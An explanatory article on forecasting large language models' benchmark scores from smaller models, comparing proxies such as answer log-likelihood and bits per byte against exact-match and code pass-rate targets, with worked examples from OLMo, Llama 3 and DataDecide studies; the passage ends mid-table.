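# Choosing a proxy metric for two-stage prediction of benchmark scores: answer log-likelihood, exact match and code pass rates

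## How benchmark scores are forecast from smaller models

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for grading the answers. Developers of large language models use benchmark scores to compare models and decide what to train next. Training a large model is expensive, and developers learn its scores only after spending most of the money. So they first train a series of much smaller models, measure how some quantity changes across the series, and extrapolate to the large model.

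The *target metric* is the score developers want to predict, such as accuracy on a multiple-choice test or the share of generated programs that pass their tests. Developers often extrapolate a *proxy metric* instead, which is easier to measure or follows a smoother trend, and then convert the predicted proxy into a predicted score. The usual proxy is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer.

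### Likelihood and bits per byte

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. An evaluator can also run the model on existing text, without generating anything, and read off the probability it assigned to each token that came next.

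Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the answer is "a cold dog", split into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The product is 0.1, so the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.30 nats or 3.32 bits. A lower NLL means the model predicted the answer better.

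Long texts have higher NLLs than short ones, so evaluators usually divide by length. Dividing by the number of tokens causes trouble when two models have different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). If another tokenizer cut "a cold dog" into five tokens and the model still gave the whole phrase a probability of 0.1, the NLL per token would fall from 1.11 bits to 0.66 with no improvement in prediction. Bytes avoid this, because the number of bytes in a text does not depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

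$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \cdot \frac{\text{average NLL per token}}{\ln 2}.$$

"A cold dog" is ten bytes long, so its score is 0.33 bits per byte under either tokenizer. Evaluators can compute this number on general text or only on a benchmark's answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, computes it only on the answers for tasks that come with a correct label or a human-written answer.

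### Compute and loss

Forecasters usually put training compute on the horizontal axis. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter per token to compute a prediction and four more to work out the update. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens comes to about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, which is the figure that Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give for one of the models whose scores they forecast.

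Average NLL per token on text held out from training is known as the model's loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained a large suite of language models in 2020 and found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute; the web explainer *scaling laws* describes these as straight lines on a log-log plot. A common form of the law is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The rest shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. Some forecasters replace $C$ with separate terms for $N$ and $D$, because compute alone does not distinguish a large model trained briefly from a small one trained for longer. Bhagia and colleagues do this because they want to forecast models trained on far more data than the compute-optimal amount.

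Such a law applies to only one training recipe. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a separate set of curves for each architecture or training corpus it compares. Trends over calendar time are different because developers change both their recipes and their training budgets. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity (average NLL per token) of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these values by release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A trend fitted to the earlier dates would have badly underestimated the later decline. This does not by itself refute a power law in compute, because the lines were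 fitted against time.

### Three ways of scoring an answer

Loss changes smoothly with scale, but most people want to forecast benchmark scores instead. How a score depends on the model's probabilities varies by type of benchmark.

In *ranked classification* the model never writes anything. Bhagia and colleagues reproduce an item from HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations with four possible continuations. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to escape a bath; in the correct continuation she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. The evaluator appends each continuation to the description in turn, computes its bits per byte, and takes the lowest as the model's answer. If the four values were 0.71, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.77, the model's answer would be the third, which is the correct one here. Accuracy is the share of items where this happens. (In another common format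 the evaluator lists all the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Bhagia and colleagues avoid it, since models do not acquire that skill until they have several billion parameters.)

*Exact match* applies when the model has to produce the answer itself. For example, a problem in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, might describe a farmer who fills six boxes with twelve eggs each and then breaks five, and the model has to work out how many are left. The model writes out some working and ends with "67 eggs". A clean-up rule extracts the last number, strips any commas or currency signs, and compares the result with the stored answer, 67. The attempt scores one. An attempt that multiplies correctly but doesn't subtract the broken eggs ends with 72 and scores zero, the same as an attempt with no correct steps.

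A *pass rate* replaces the comparison with an automatic check. For code, this usually means unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted function on chosen inputs and check its output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex, OpenAI's early code model, had a 0.9 probability of passing in a single attempt on the problem that asks for a function that adds one to every element of a list. The probability was 0.005 on a harder problem, which asks the model to undo a cyclic shuffling of characters.

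That second figure shows why the number of attempts matters. The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. An evaluator could draw $k$ attempts per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ of attempts per problem (they use 200), count the $c$ that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

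which they then average over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts, out of the $n$ drawn, that contain no success. Each such group is a fair sample of $k$ attempts, so the average over groups is an unbiased estimate. With ten attempts, two successes and $k = 5$, the fraction is 56/252 and pass@5 comes out at 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to estimate the single-attempt success rate as $2/10$ and compute $1 - 0.8^5$, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low. For $k = 1$ the two agree, and both reduce to $c/n$.

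Pass@k scores depend strongly on $k$. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The scores also depend on sampling settings. For a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@k can also be used for tasks other than code. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, apply it to GSM8K and to MATH, a set of competition problems. They point out that any evaluation based on open-ended samples requires choices about sampling that a multiple-choice test does not.

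### The forecast as two functions

Two-stage prediction separates what happens to the proxy as models grow from what the proxy implies about the score:

$$\text{proxy} = f(\text{compute}), \qquad \text{score} = g(\text{proxy}).$$

The forecast for a model with compute $C$ is therefore $g(f(C))$. The function $f$ is typically a power law. The function $g$, called the *mapping*, is often a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance, steep in the middle and flat near its ceiling.

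An invented case shows how the pieces fit together. A developer wants to know how a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOPs will do on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%. The developer trains four small models, measures the bits per byte $b$ of the correct answers, and fits

$$b = f(C) = 0.5 + 0.9\left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{-0.1}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = g(b) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{10(b - 0.8)}}.$$

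| Training compute (FLOPs) | Bits per byte of the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 1.40 | 25% |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.21 | 26% |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.07 | 30% |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.95 | 39% |
| $10^{24}$ (forecast) | 0.73 | 76% |

The accuracy column for the small models is of little use for forecasting because two of the four score barely above guessing. The method is appealing because the proxy column changes steadily from the smallest model onward. But none of the small models scores above 39%, so they cover only the lower part of the sigmoid, and the height of the curve at 0.73 bits per byte depends on its assumed shape. The curve is also steep there. If the large model's true value were 0.78 instead of 0.73, the same mapping would give 67%, so an error of 0.05 in the first stage changes the predicted accuracy by nine points.

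*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for a model with 405 billion parameters and a budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. Meta's developers fitted the first stage, from compute to the normalized NLL of the correct answer, on small models trained with at most $10^{22}$ FLOPs. To cover the missing upper part of the sigmoid, they added the older and larger Llama 2 models, which had a different data mix and tokenizer. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the forecast was only slightly below the final score. Adding the Llama 2 models assumes that two models with the same proxy value get the same score, however they were trained. The whole method relies on this assumption to some degree, because the function $g$ has no other input.

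Developers still use the same structure. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* fits a power law and a sigmoid for each of 17 tasks and combines the results into CORE, an aggregate benchmark score. For a model left out of every fit, the forecast was 0.3837 and the measured score was 0.3865. The forecast was close, but the model was small by current standards, at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

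### What developers use the forecasts for

Most of these forecasts are used to compare options. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, list choices of architecture, pretraining corpus and training recipe as typical. A forecast that is off by several points can still help choose between two corpora if it ranks the better one first. Meta used a method similar to its two-stage forecast to pick the data mix for Llama 3. The Olmo 3 developers measure bits per byte on benchmark answers when they compare data using models of up to about a billion parameters, because models that small tend to score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small experiments pick the best pretraining data, found that the compute needed varies widely by benchmark. Small runs were enough to predict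 the best data on ARC Easy, while HellaSwag took substantially more compute.

Deciding on a single large run requires a prediction of the actual benchmark score, or of the compute needed to reach it. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* uses its curves to estimate the compute needed for a target score. It projects that a plain architecture would need about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as one of its modified versions to match GPT-3's reference scores, assuming that the small-scale trends continue.

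Safety is the other reason to forecast benchmark scores early. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), having some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that reliable forecasts of benchmark accuracy would help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to compare perplexity with one another and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is convenient for such comparisons, but a safety team that wants to know whether a model can write a working exploit still has to predict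 a success rate from it.

### Which proxy, when the model must write the answer?

The evidence for two-stage prediction comes disproportionately from multiple-choice benchmarks. Llama 3's published example is a multiple-choice test, *DataDecide* uses ten of them, and Bhagia and colleagues work with ranked classification throughout. The likelihood of the correct option is an obvious proxy in this setting, because the evaluator already computes it to score each item.

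Many of the benchmarks that developers now care about are scored by exact match or code pass rate. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied twelve benchmarks, including three scored by exact match (GSM8K and the question-answering sets TriviaQA and WebQS) and two scored by pass rate (HumanEval and LBPP, another set of programming problems). They write of the method of Bhagia and colleagues that "it is not obvious how to choose or calibrate the proxy" when the target is something like a code pass rate or exact-match generation. They instead drop the proxy and fit a law that predicts the score directly from compute.

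Using likelihood as the proxy raises two separate problems. The first is choosing which text's likelihood to measure. It could be the bare final answer, a full worked solution, or a *reference solution* such as the program supplied with the benchmark, which is usually one of many correct ones. The second is calibration, which requires a curve that maps this likelihood to the success rate of the model's own sampled text, and a reason to think the curve still holds for a model larger than any used to fit it.

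## Why forecasters predict log-likelihood before accuracy

Forecasting a score by way of a likelihood means fitting two curves instead of one, and either curve can be wrong. The case for doing it anyway rests on three premises:

1. In models cheap enough to train for a forecast, the target metric sits near its floor, or noise hides its trend.
2. In those same models, the log-likelihood of the correct answer already improves smoothly with scale.
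3. A stable mapping leads from that log-likelihood to the score, and it still holds for the large model.

Small models are mostly enough to test the claims about the floor and smoothness. Testing the mapping also requires large models, and the result may differ between multiple-choice tests, exact match and code.

### How much a near-zero score can resolve

HumanEval has 164 problems, so with one attempt at each the only possible scores are 0, 0.61%, 1.22% and so on. Suppose a small model's true pass rate is 0.2%. The chance that every attempt fails is

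$$(1 - 0.002)^{164} \approx 0.72.$$

In the other 28% of cases, the measured score is at least 0.61%, three times the true value. A model with twice the true pass rate, 0.4%, still has a 52% chance of scoring zero. If an evaluator runs both models once, the better one scores higher only 38% of the time. They tie 46% of the time, and the worse one scores higher the remaining 16%.

This treats all problems as equally hard, which makes little difference here. If a single easy problem accounted for every pass, the chance of a zero would be 67% instead of 72%.

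Rates this low occur in practice, and not only in tiny models. *Olmo 3* reports a score of 0.2% for the older OLMo 2 7B on a set of LeetCode problems, programming puzzles of the kind used in job interviews. Olmo 3 7B itself gets 1.4% on that set and 75.5% on GSM8K. Its pretraining took roughly $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, about 25 times the compute used for the largest of the small models behind the Llama 3 forecast. At this scale, GSM8K scores are no longer near zero, but scores on harder benchmarks are.

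More attempts make a low pass rate easier to measure. Measuring a 0.2% pass rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 50,000 attempts, or 300 per problem, and some forecasters keep sampling until something passes. Resampling doesn't help with ranked classification, because the model generates nothing and rerunning the test gives the same answers. Weak models score near chance on these tests, and on 1,000 four-option questions the standard error at that level is about 1.4 points. That is larger than the rise from 25% to 26% between the two smallest models in the invented forecast above.

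### Noise that comes from training

Scores would vary even on a test with unlimited questions, because the model itself keeps changing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) of a one-billion-parameter run. Rerunning training with a different random seed also changes the score. *DataDecide* reports standard deviations between such reruns of up to two points on most tasks for some corpora.

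Heineman and colleagues compare this variation with the differences that a benchmark is supposed to detect. Their measure of signal takes the final scores of several models trained with similar compute. Their measure of noise takes the scores of the last few checkpoints of one run:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{mean score}}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of scores}}{\text{mean score}}.$$

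Dividing by the mean makes accuracy and bits per byte comparable, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Measuring checkpoint noise requires no additional training runs. To test whether it can substitute for kinds of noise that do, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in random initialization and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that were noisy across checkpoints were also noisy across these runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86).

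The signal measure depends on the two most extreme models, but replacing it with the relative standard deviation across models changes little. A more serious concern is that the researchers tried over twenty measures of spread and kept the one that best predicted whether small experiments rank corpora correctly, so the correlation they report between signal-to-noise ratio and correct ranking ($R = 0.79$) is probably somewhat too high.

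The study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, and 465 models (375 according to its abstract), many of them checkpoints of the same few runs. It measures signal as the widest gap in score between comparable models and noise as the standard deviation of scores across checkpoints, both relative to the average score. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, pass rates for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens have a signal of 0.221 and a noise of 0.251, a ratio of 0.88. At seven billion parameters the ratio rises to 5.1. Training the smaller models takes about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, twice the compute of the largest of Llama 3's small models.

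TriviaQA, an exact-match benchmark, is a counterexample, with a ratio of 28 at the smaller size. HellaSwag's is 40. The premise about the floor therefore holds for only some benchmarks, and difficulty matters more than answer format. It does hold for hard mathematics and code at the scales where most forecasters work.

### Why likelihood can improve while the score stays at zero

If a model gives each token of a 20-token benchmark answer a probability of 0.6, its chance of generating exactly that text is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.00004. For a stronger model that gives each token 0.7, the chance is about 0.0008. On 164 such problems, the expected number of exact reproductions is 0.006 for the weaker model and 0.13 for the stronger, so both will usually score zero. The average NLL per answer, however, falls from 10.2 nats for the weaker model to 7.1 for the stronger. Every problem contributes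 to that average, including those neither model solves.

The NLL can improve while accuracy is still near chance, but not necessarily smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) was an early test of this, on tasks where scores stay near chance and then rise suddenly with scale. On three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the target answers kept improving with compute while the error rate was still close to random. But loss fell on the wrong answers too, so some of the improvement had nothing to do with telling right answers from wrong ones. On three tasks where the model had to write its answer (modified arithmetic, unscrambling words and phonetic transcription), the loss curve had an "elbow" where the error rate started to fall. A power law fitted to models below the elbow would miss the faster improvement above it.

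Heineman and colleagues give broader evidence by scoring each benchmark with both its usual metric and the bits per byte of the correct answer. The ratios below are for one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs of training corpora that 150-million-parameter models rank in the same order as the one-billion-parameter models do.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs in the same order, usual score | Pairs in the same order, bits per byte |
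|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 11.5 | 9.9 | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

The ratio rises most where the usual score is least useful, from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. It falls slightly on DROP, on the commonsense test WinoGrande and on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Switching to bits per byte improved the ordering on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and reduced the error of extrapolation to a model with 13 billion parameters on 73%.

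The definition of a correctly ordered pair applies the same metric to the small models and the large ones. The 76.7% for GSM8K therefore means that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. It does not show that they predict how many word problems the large models solve. The table is strong evidence that answer likelihood is smooth and measurable in small models, but it does not settle whether answer likelihood is the right thing to measure.

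### Ranking training corpora by likelihood

*DataDecide* tests small models' likelihoods against large models' actual scores. Its researchers trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For each corpus, they used the average score of the three largest models as the reference score. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs of corpora for which a small experiment picks the one with the higher reference score, and guessing would get 50%.

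Ranking corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters puts about 80% of pairs in the same order as the larger target model does, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking them by the length-normalized probability of the correct answer works as well or better at most small scales. This kind of proxy orders more than 80% of pairs correctly on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU, using 0.01% of the target model's compute.

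The code results are the most encouraging for anyone forecasting pass rates. On HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' own scores rank corpora no better than guessing, and switching to the probability of the reference solution raises decision accuracy to about 80%. The target here is still the large models' real score. (The table above gives raw HumanEval scores more credit, at 74%, so the size of the gain probably depends on how evaluators measure a pass.)

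On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, however, decision accuracy stayed close to 50% with either metric. It exceeded 80% only when the researchers also changed the target, predicting which corpus would give the large model the higher answer *probability*. The original target may have been mostly noise, since one-billion-parameter models solve almost none of these problems and no proxy can predict the order of random scores. GSM8K's signal-to-noise ratio of 1.2 fits this explanation. MATH fits it less well, because its ratio of 1.9 is almost the same as MBPP's 2.0, and likelihood worked on MBPP. Alternatively, the likelihood of a reference answer may be a worse guide to solving mathematics problems than to writing short programs, at least at this size. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

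The multiple-choice results also suggest caution about what likelihood measures. The summed probability of all the options, right and wrong, ranked corpora about as well as the probability of the right one, yet that sum cannot reflect any ability to choose between options. *DataDecide* suggests that it may reflect exposure to the subject matter, which would make it a good sign of a suitable corpus but a poor sign of correct answers. Once the small models' compute was within a factor of ten of the target's, plain accuracy and proxies that penalize probability on wrong options tended to become better guides than the probability of the correct answer. On some tasks, the probability of the correct answer even became a worse guide as the small models grew.

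*Olmo 3* fits this pattern. It uses bits per byte for small experiments, then switches to actual benchmark scores for decisions about the final pretraining run and the training stage after it.

### Why a good ranking is not yet a forecast

Suppose three corpora would give a large model pass rates of 12%, 20% and 31%. A proxy that puts them in this order gets every pair right, even if its values would suggest pass rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. Because only the order matters, any increasing curve from proxy to pass rate would work, and forecasters don't have to fit one. An error that affects all the corpora equally cancels out. Forecasters also don't have to extrapolate a scaling law over compute, because the small models being compared are all the same size. Ordering 80% of pairs correctly is useful for choosing data, but it gives almost no indication of whether the large model will pass 12% of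 the problems or 60%.

A decent forecast also doesn't guarantee a good ranking of corpora. *DataDecide* fitted two-stage forecasts to each corpus, and on the multiple-choice tests these missed the one-billion-parameter models' accuracy by about three points on average. If two corpora differ by one point, errors of that size can easily reverse their order. None of the paper's eight fitting methods ranked corpora better, for the same compute, than training models at one small size and comparing them directly.

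One comparison among those methods is good evidence for using a proxy. The researchers also fitted accuracy to compute in a single step, with the formula

$$\text{accuracy}(C) = \frac{a}{1 + \exp\!\left[-k\left(A\,C^{-\alpha} + E - L_0\right)\right]} + b.$$

This is the two-stage forecast with the loss law substituted into the sigmoid, so both methods can draw exactly the same curves. Yet the average error was 42.3 points in one step and 3.1 in two. The likely reason is that accuracies alone cannot determine the constants. $k$, $A$, $E$ and $L_0$ affect the curve only through the products $kA$ and $k(E - L_0)$, and many combinations fit a few points near chance about equally well. Measured losses determine $A$, $\alpha$ and $E$ separately, and the sigmoid can then be fitted to intermediate checkpoints too, which supply many more points. This result covers one formula on multiple-choice tests,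 and simpler laws that predict accuracy directly may do much better.

For generated answers, Heineman and colleagues report the error at each stage of forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model from the same model ladder that Bhagia and colleagues used. On MBPP, the predicted bits per byte were off by 0.5% of the true value and the predicted pass rate by 11.6%. The errors were 5.9% and 20.6% on GSM8K, and 3.9% and 24.0% (7.7 points in absolute terms) on HumanEval. The larger second error doesn't prove that the mapping failed, because the two percentages are in different units and the steep part of a sigmoid magnifies small errors. By contrast, on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test that the 13-billion-parameter model nearly saturates, the bits per byte were off by 32% and the score by only 3%.

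### Loss on the task's answers or loss on general text

So far the proxy has been the likelihood of a benchmark's own answers. An older and cheaper alternative is the model's loss on general text, which developers track anyway and which requires no reference answers. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three web corpora and related their loss $L$ on C4, a collection of web pages, to their average error rate on a set of benchmarks:

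$$\text{error}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}.$$

The constants $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ come from the fit. The error is close to its ceiling $\epsilon$ at high loss and falls increasingly fast as the loss decreases. Combined with a law for $L$, the formula predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from runs that used a twentieth of its compute. The prediction differed from the true value by 0.05% to 2.94%, depending on the training corpus.

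The same approach was far less reliable for single benchmarks than for the average, and on HellaSwag it missed the error rate by 26% to 82%. Irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel in an average of 17. Gadre and colleagues leave the prediction of individual tasks to future work. They also chose their 17 benchmarks from 46 by requiring that at least one model with 154 million parameters score ten points above chance. That is reasonable for fitting a curve, but it excludes the benchmarks for which forecasters most need a proxy. Even the average was sensitive to the choice of models. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the second fit, one error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

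For a single hard task, the curve of score against general loss can bend sharply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on three tasks against pretraining loss, using checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The scores show a clear tipping point as the loss falls. A forecaster whose models all have losses above that point has no data on where it is.

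General loss also combines many kinds of text, and a change in training data can lower the loss on one kind while raising it on another. Gadre and colleagues found that their loss forecasts often failed on code when the models had trained only on English web pages. Comparing models from different families is harder still. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text and compared that order with the models' scores on six difficult benchmarks. The mean rank correlation was 0.36, and the correlation on competitive programming was 0.25. These models differ in both pretraining and later fine-tuning, so ranking them is much harder than extrapolating from one training recipe. Patel and colleagues got better rankings from token-level statistics on worked solutions, a method they also tried on the *DataDecide* models.

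## Multiple-choice tests: where the mapping was developed

Ranked classification suits two-stage prediction unusually well because the proxy and the score are computed from the same likelihoods. Researchers don't have to choose a reference text or sample answers.

### Llama 3 and ARC Challenge

Meta's forecast for its 405-billion-parameter model, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, used smaller models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, trained at compute budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs. At each budget, Meta's developers tried several sizes, fitted a parabola to the validation losses, and took its minimum as the compute-optimal model. Compute could be the forecast's only input because it used only these compute-optimal models, so each budget implied one model size and one amount of data. Extrapolating the same trend to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs suggested 402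 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, so the model Meta trained was close to the compute-optimal trend on which it had fitted the forecast.

For the first stage, the developers fitted a straight line between training compute and the normalized NLL of the correct answers on ARC Challenge. Unlike the power law given earlier, a straight line has no floor $E$, so it can hold only over a limited range. For the second stage, they fitted a sigmoid, partly to the Llama 2 models.

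The first stage extrapolated over a 3,800-fold increase in compute, and the final forecast was still only slightly too low. That is impressive, but Meta published the curves only for ARC Challenge, and a single success gives little idea of how often the method fails.

### The OLMo ladder

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks. They forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens ("7B") and one with 13.2 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens ("13B"). To do this, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mix. The ladder has one model for each combination of four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and four ratios of training tokens to parameters (20, 40, 100 and 200, where 20 is roughly compute-optimal). The whole ladder took $5.2 \times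 10^{21}$ FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the compute for the 7B model, 1.3% for the 13B model, and just under 1% for the two combined.

The two targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. They also trained for longer relative to their size, on roughly 570 and 380 tokens per parameter. The first stage therefore has separate terms for parameters $N$ and tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

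$L$ is the *task loss*, the bits per byte of the correct answers on one benchmark. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training data grow. Each benchmark has its own five constants, fitted to the final losses of the 16 models. The fit excludes intermediate checkpoints, although they would supply many more points. Developers lower the learning rate (the size of each training update) during a run, which has a large effect on loss, so a model halfway through a long run is not equivalent to a finished model trained on the same number of tokens.

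The second stage is a sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b.$$

The curve's two flat ends are at heights $b$ and $a + b$, its midpoint is at $L_0$, and $k$ sets its steepness. Intermediate checkpoints fall on the same curve as finished models, so the fit has about 1,400 points per benchmark. The researchers smooth these points with a moving average and discard the first tenth of each run because it is too noisy.

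The ladder models are too weak to show where accuracy levels off. Meta dealt with this by adding larger, older models. Bhagia and colleagues instead add one artificial point, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. The point is correct by definition, since a loss of zero means the model gives the right answer a probability of one. But it is far from the losses of any real model, so it does little to determine the curve's height at the target models' losses.

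| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
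| ARC Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts are within 2.1 points of the true scores. On the other four, the average error is 6.9 points. Before fitting anything, the researchers had dropped two other benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because accuracy on them did not rise steadily across the ladder. Counting these two, only four of the ten candidate benchmarks have good forecasts.

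The poor forecasts were hard to anticipate from the fits. Both curves matched the ladder models closely on all eight benchmarks, with average errors of at most 1.2% for the loss and 2.6% for the accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues note that the poorly predicted benchmarks tend to be those whose scores vary more between neighboring checkpoints. But noise in the target scores can't fully explain the misses. ARC Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a score near 62% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, while the forecasts missed by 10.4 and 11.1 points in the same direction. If noise caused these misses, it probably did so by distorting the fitted curves.

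Meta's successful forecast was also for ARC Challenge. It may have done well because the Llama 2 models supplied measurements in the part of the sigmoid where the ladder has none. The largest of Meta's small models also used about five times as much compute as the largest in the ladder. The two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure of the cause.

### Which stage caused the errors

Bhagia and colleagues also fed each target's true task loss into the sigmoid, which removes the first stage's error. On ARC Challenge, the predicted accuracy for the 7B model was still 7.6% (about 4.7 points) too low. The remaining 5.7 points of error came from the first stage, which had overestimated the loss. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecasts were within 3%, and most of the error came from the sigmoid. On CommonsenseQA, the sigmoid's predictions were within 3%, but the first stage had underestimated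 the loss.

One of the four successes was partly luck. On Social IQa, the sigmoid overestimated the 7B model's accuracy by 4.7%, or 2.8 points, when given the true loss. The first stage had overestimated the loss, which lowered the forecast, so the final error was only 1.2 points. MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA are the only benchmarks where both stages were accurate to within 3%.

Across all eight benchmarks, the average error in the predicted loss was 5.2% for the 7B model and 6.6% for the 13B. The sigmoid's average error when given the true loss was 3.7% and 3.5%, respectively. Neither stage was consistently less accurate than the other.

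These results apply only to ranked classification. The ladder could not forecast MMLU scores in the letter format, where small models score near chance and show no trend to extrapolate.

### Why the right answer's likelihood is incomplete

The ladder's proxy ignores the wrong options, although the score depends on them. Consider two models answering one question whose options all have the same length:

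| | Probability of the right option | Probability of the best wrong option | NLL of the right option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.91 nats | correct |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.22 nats | wrong |

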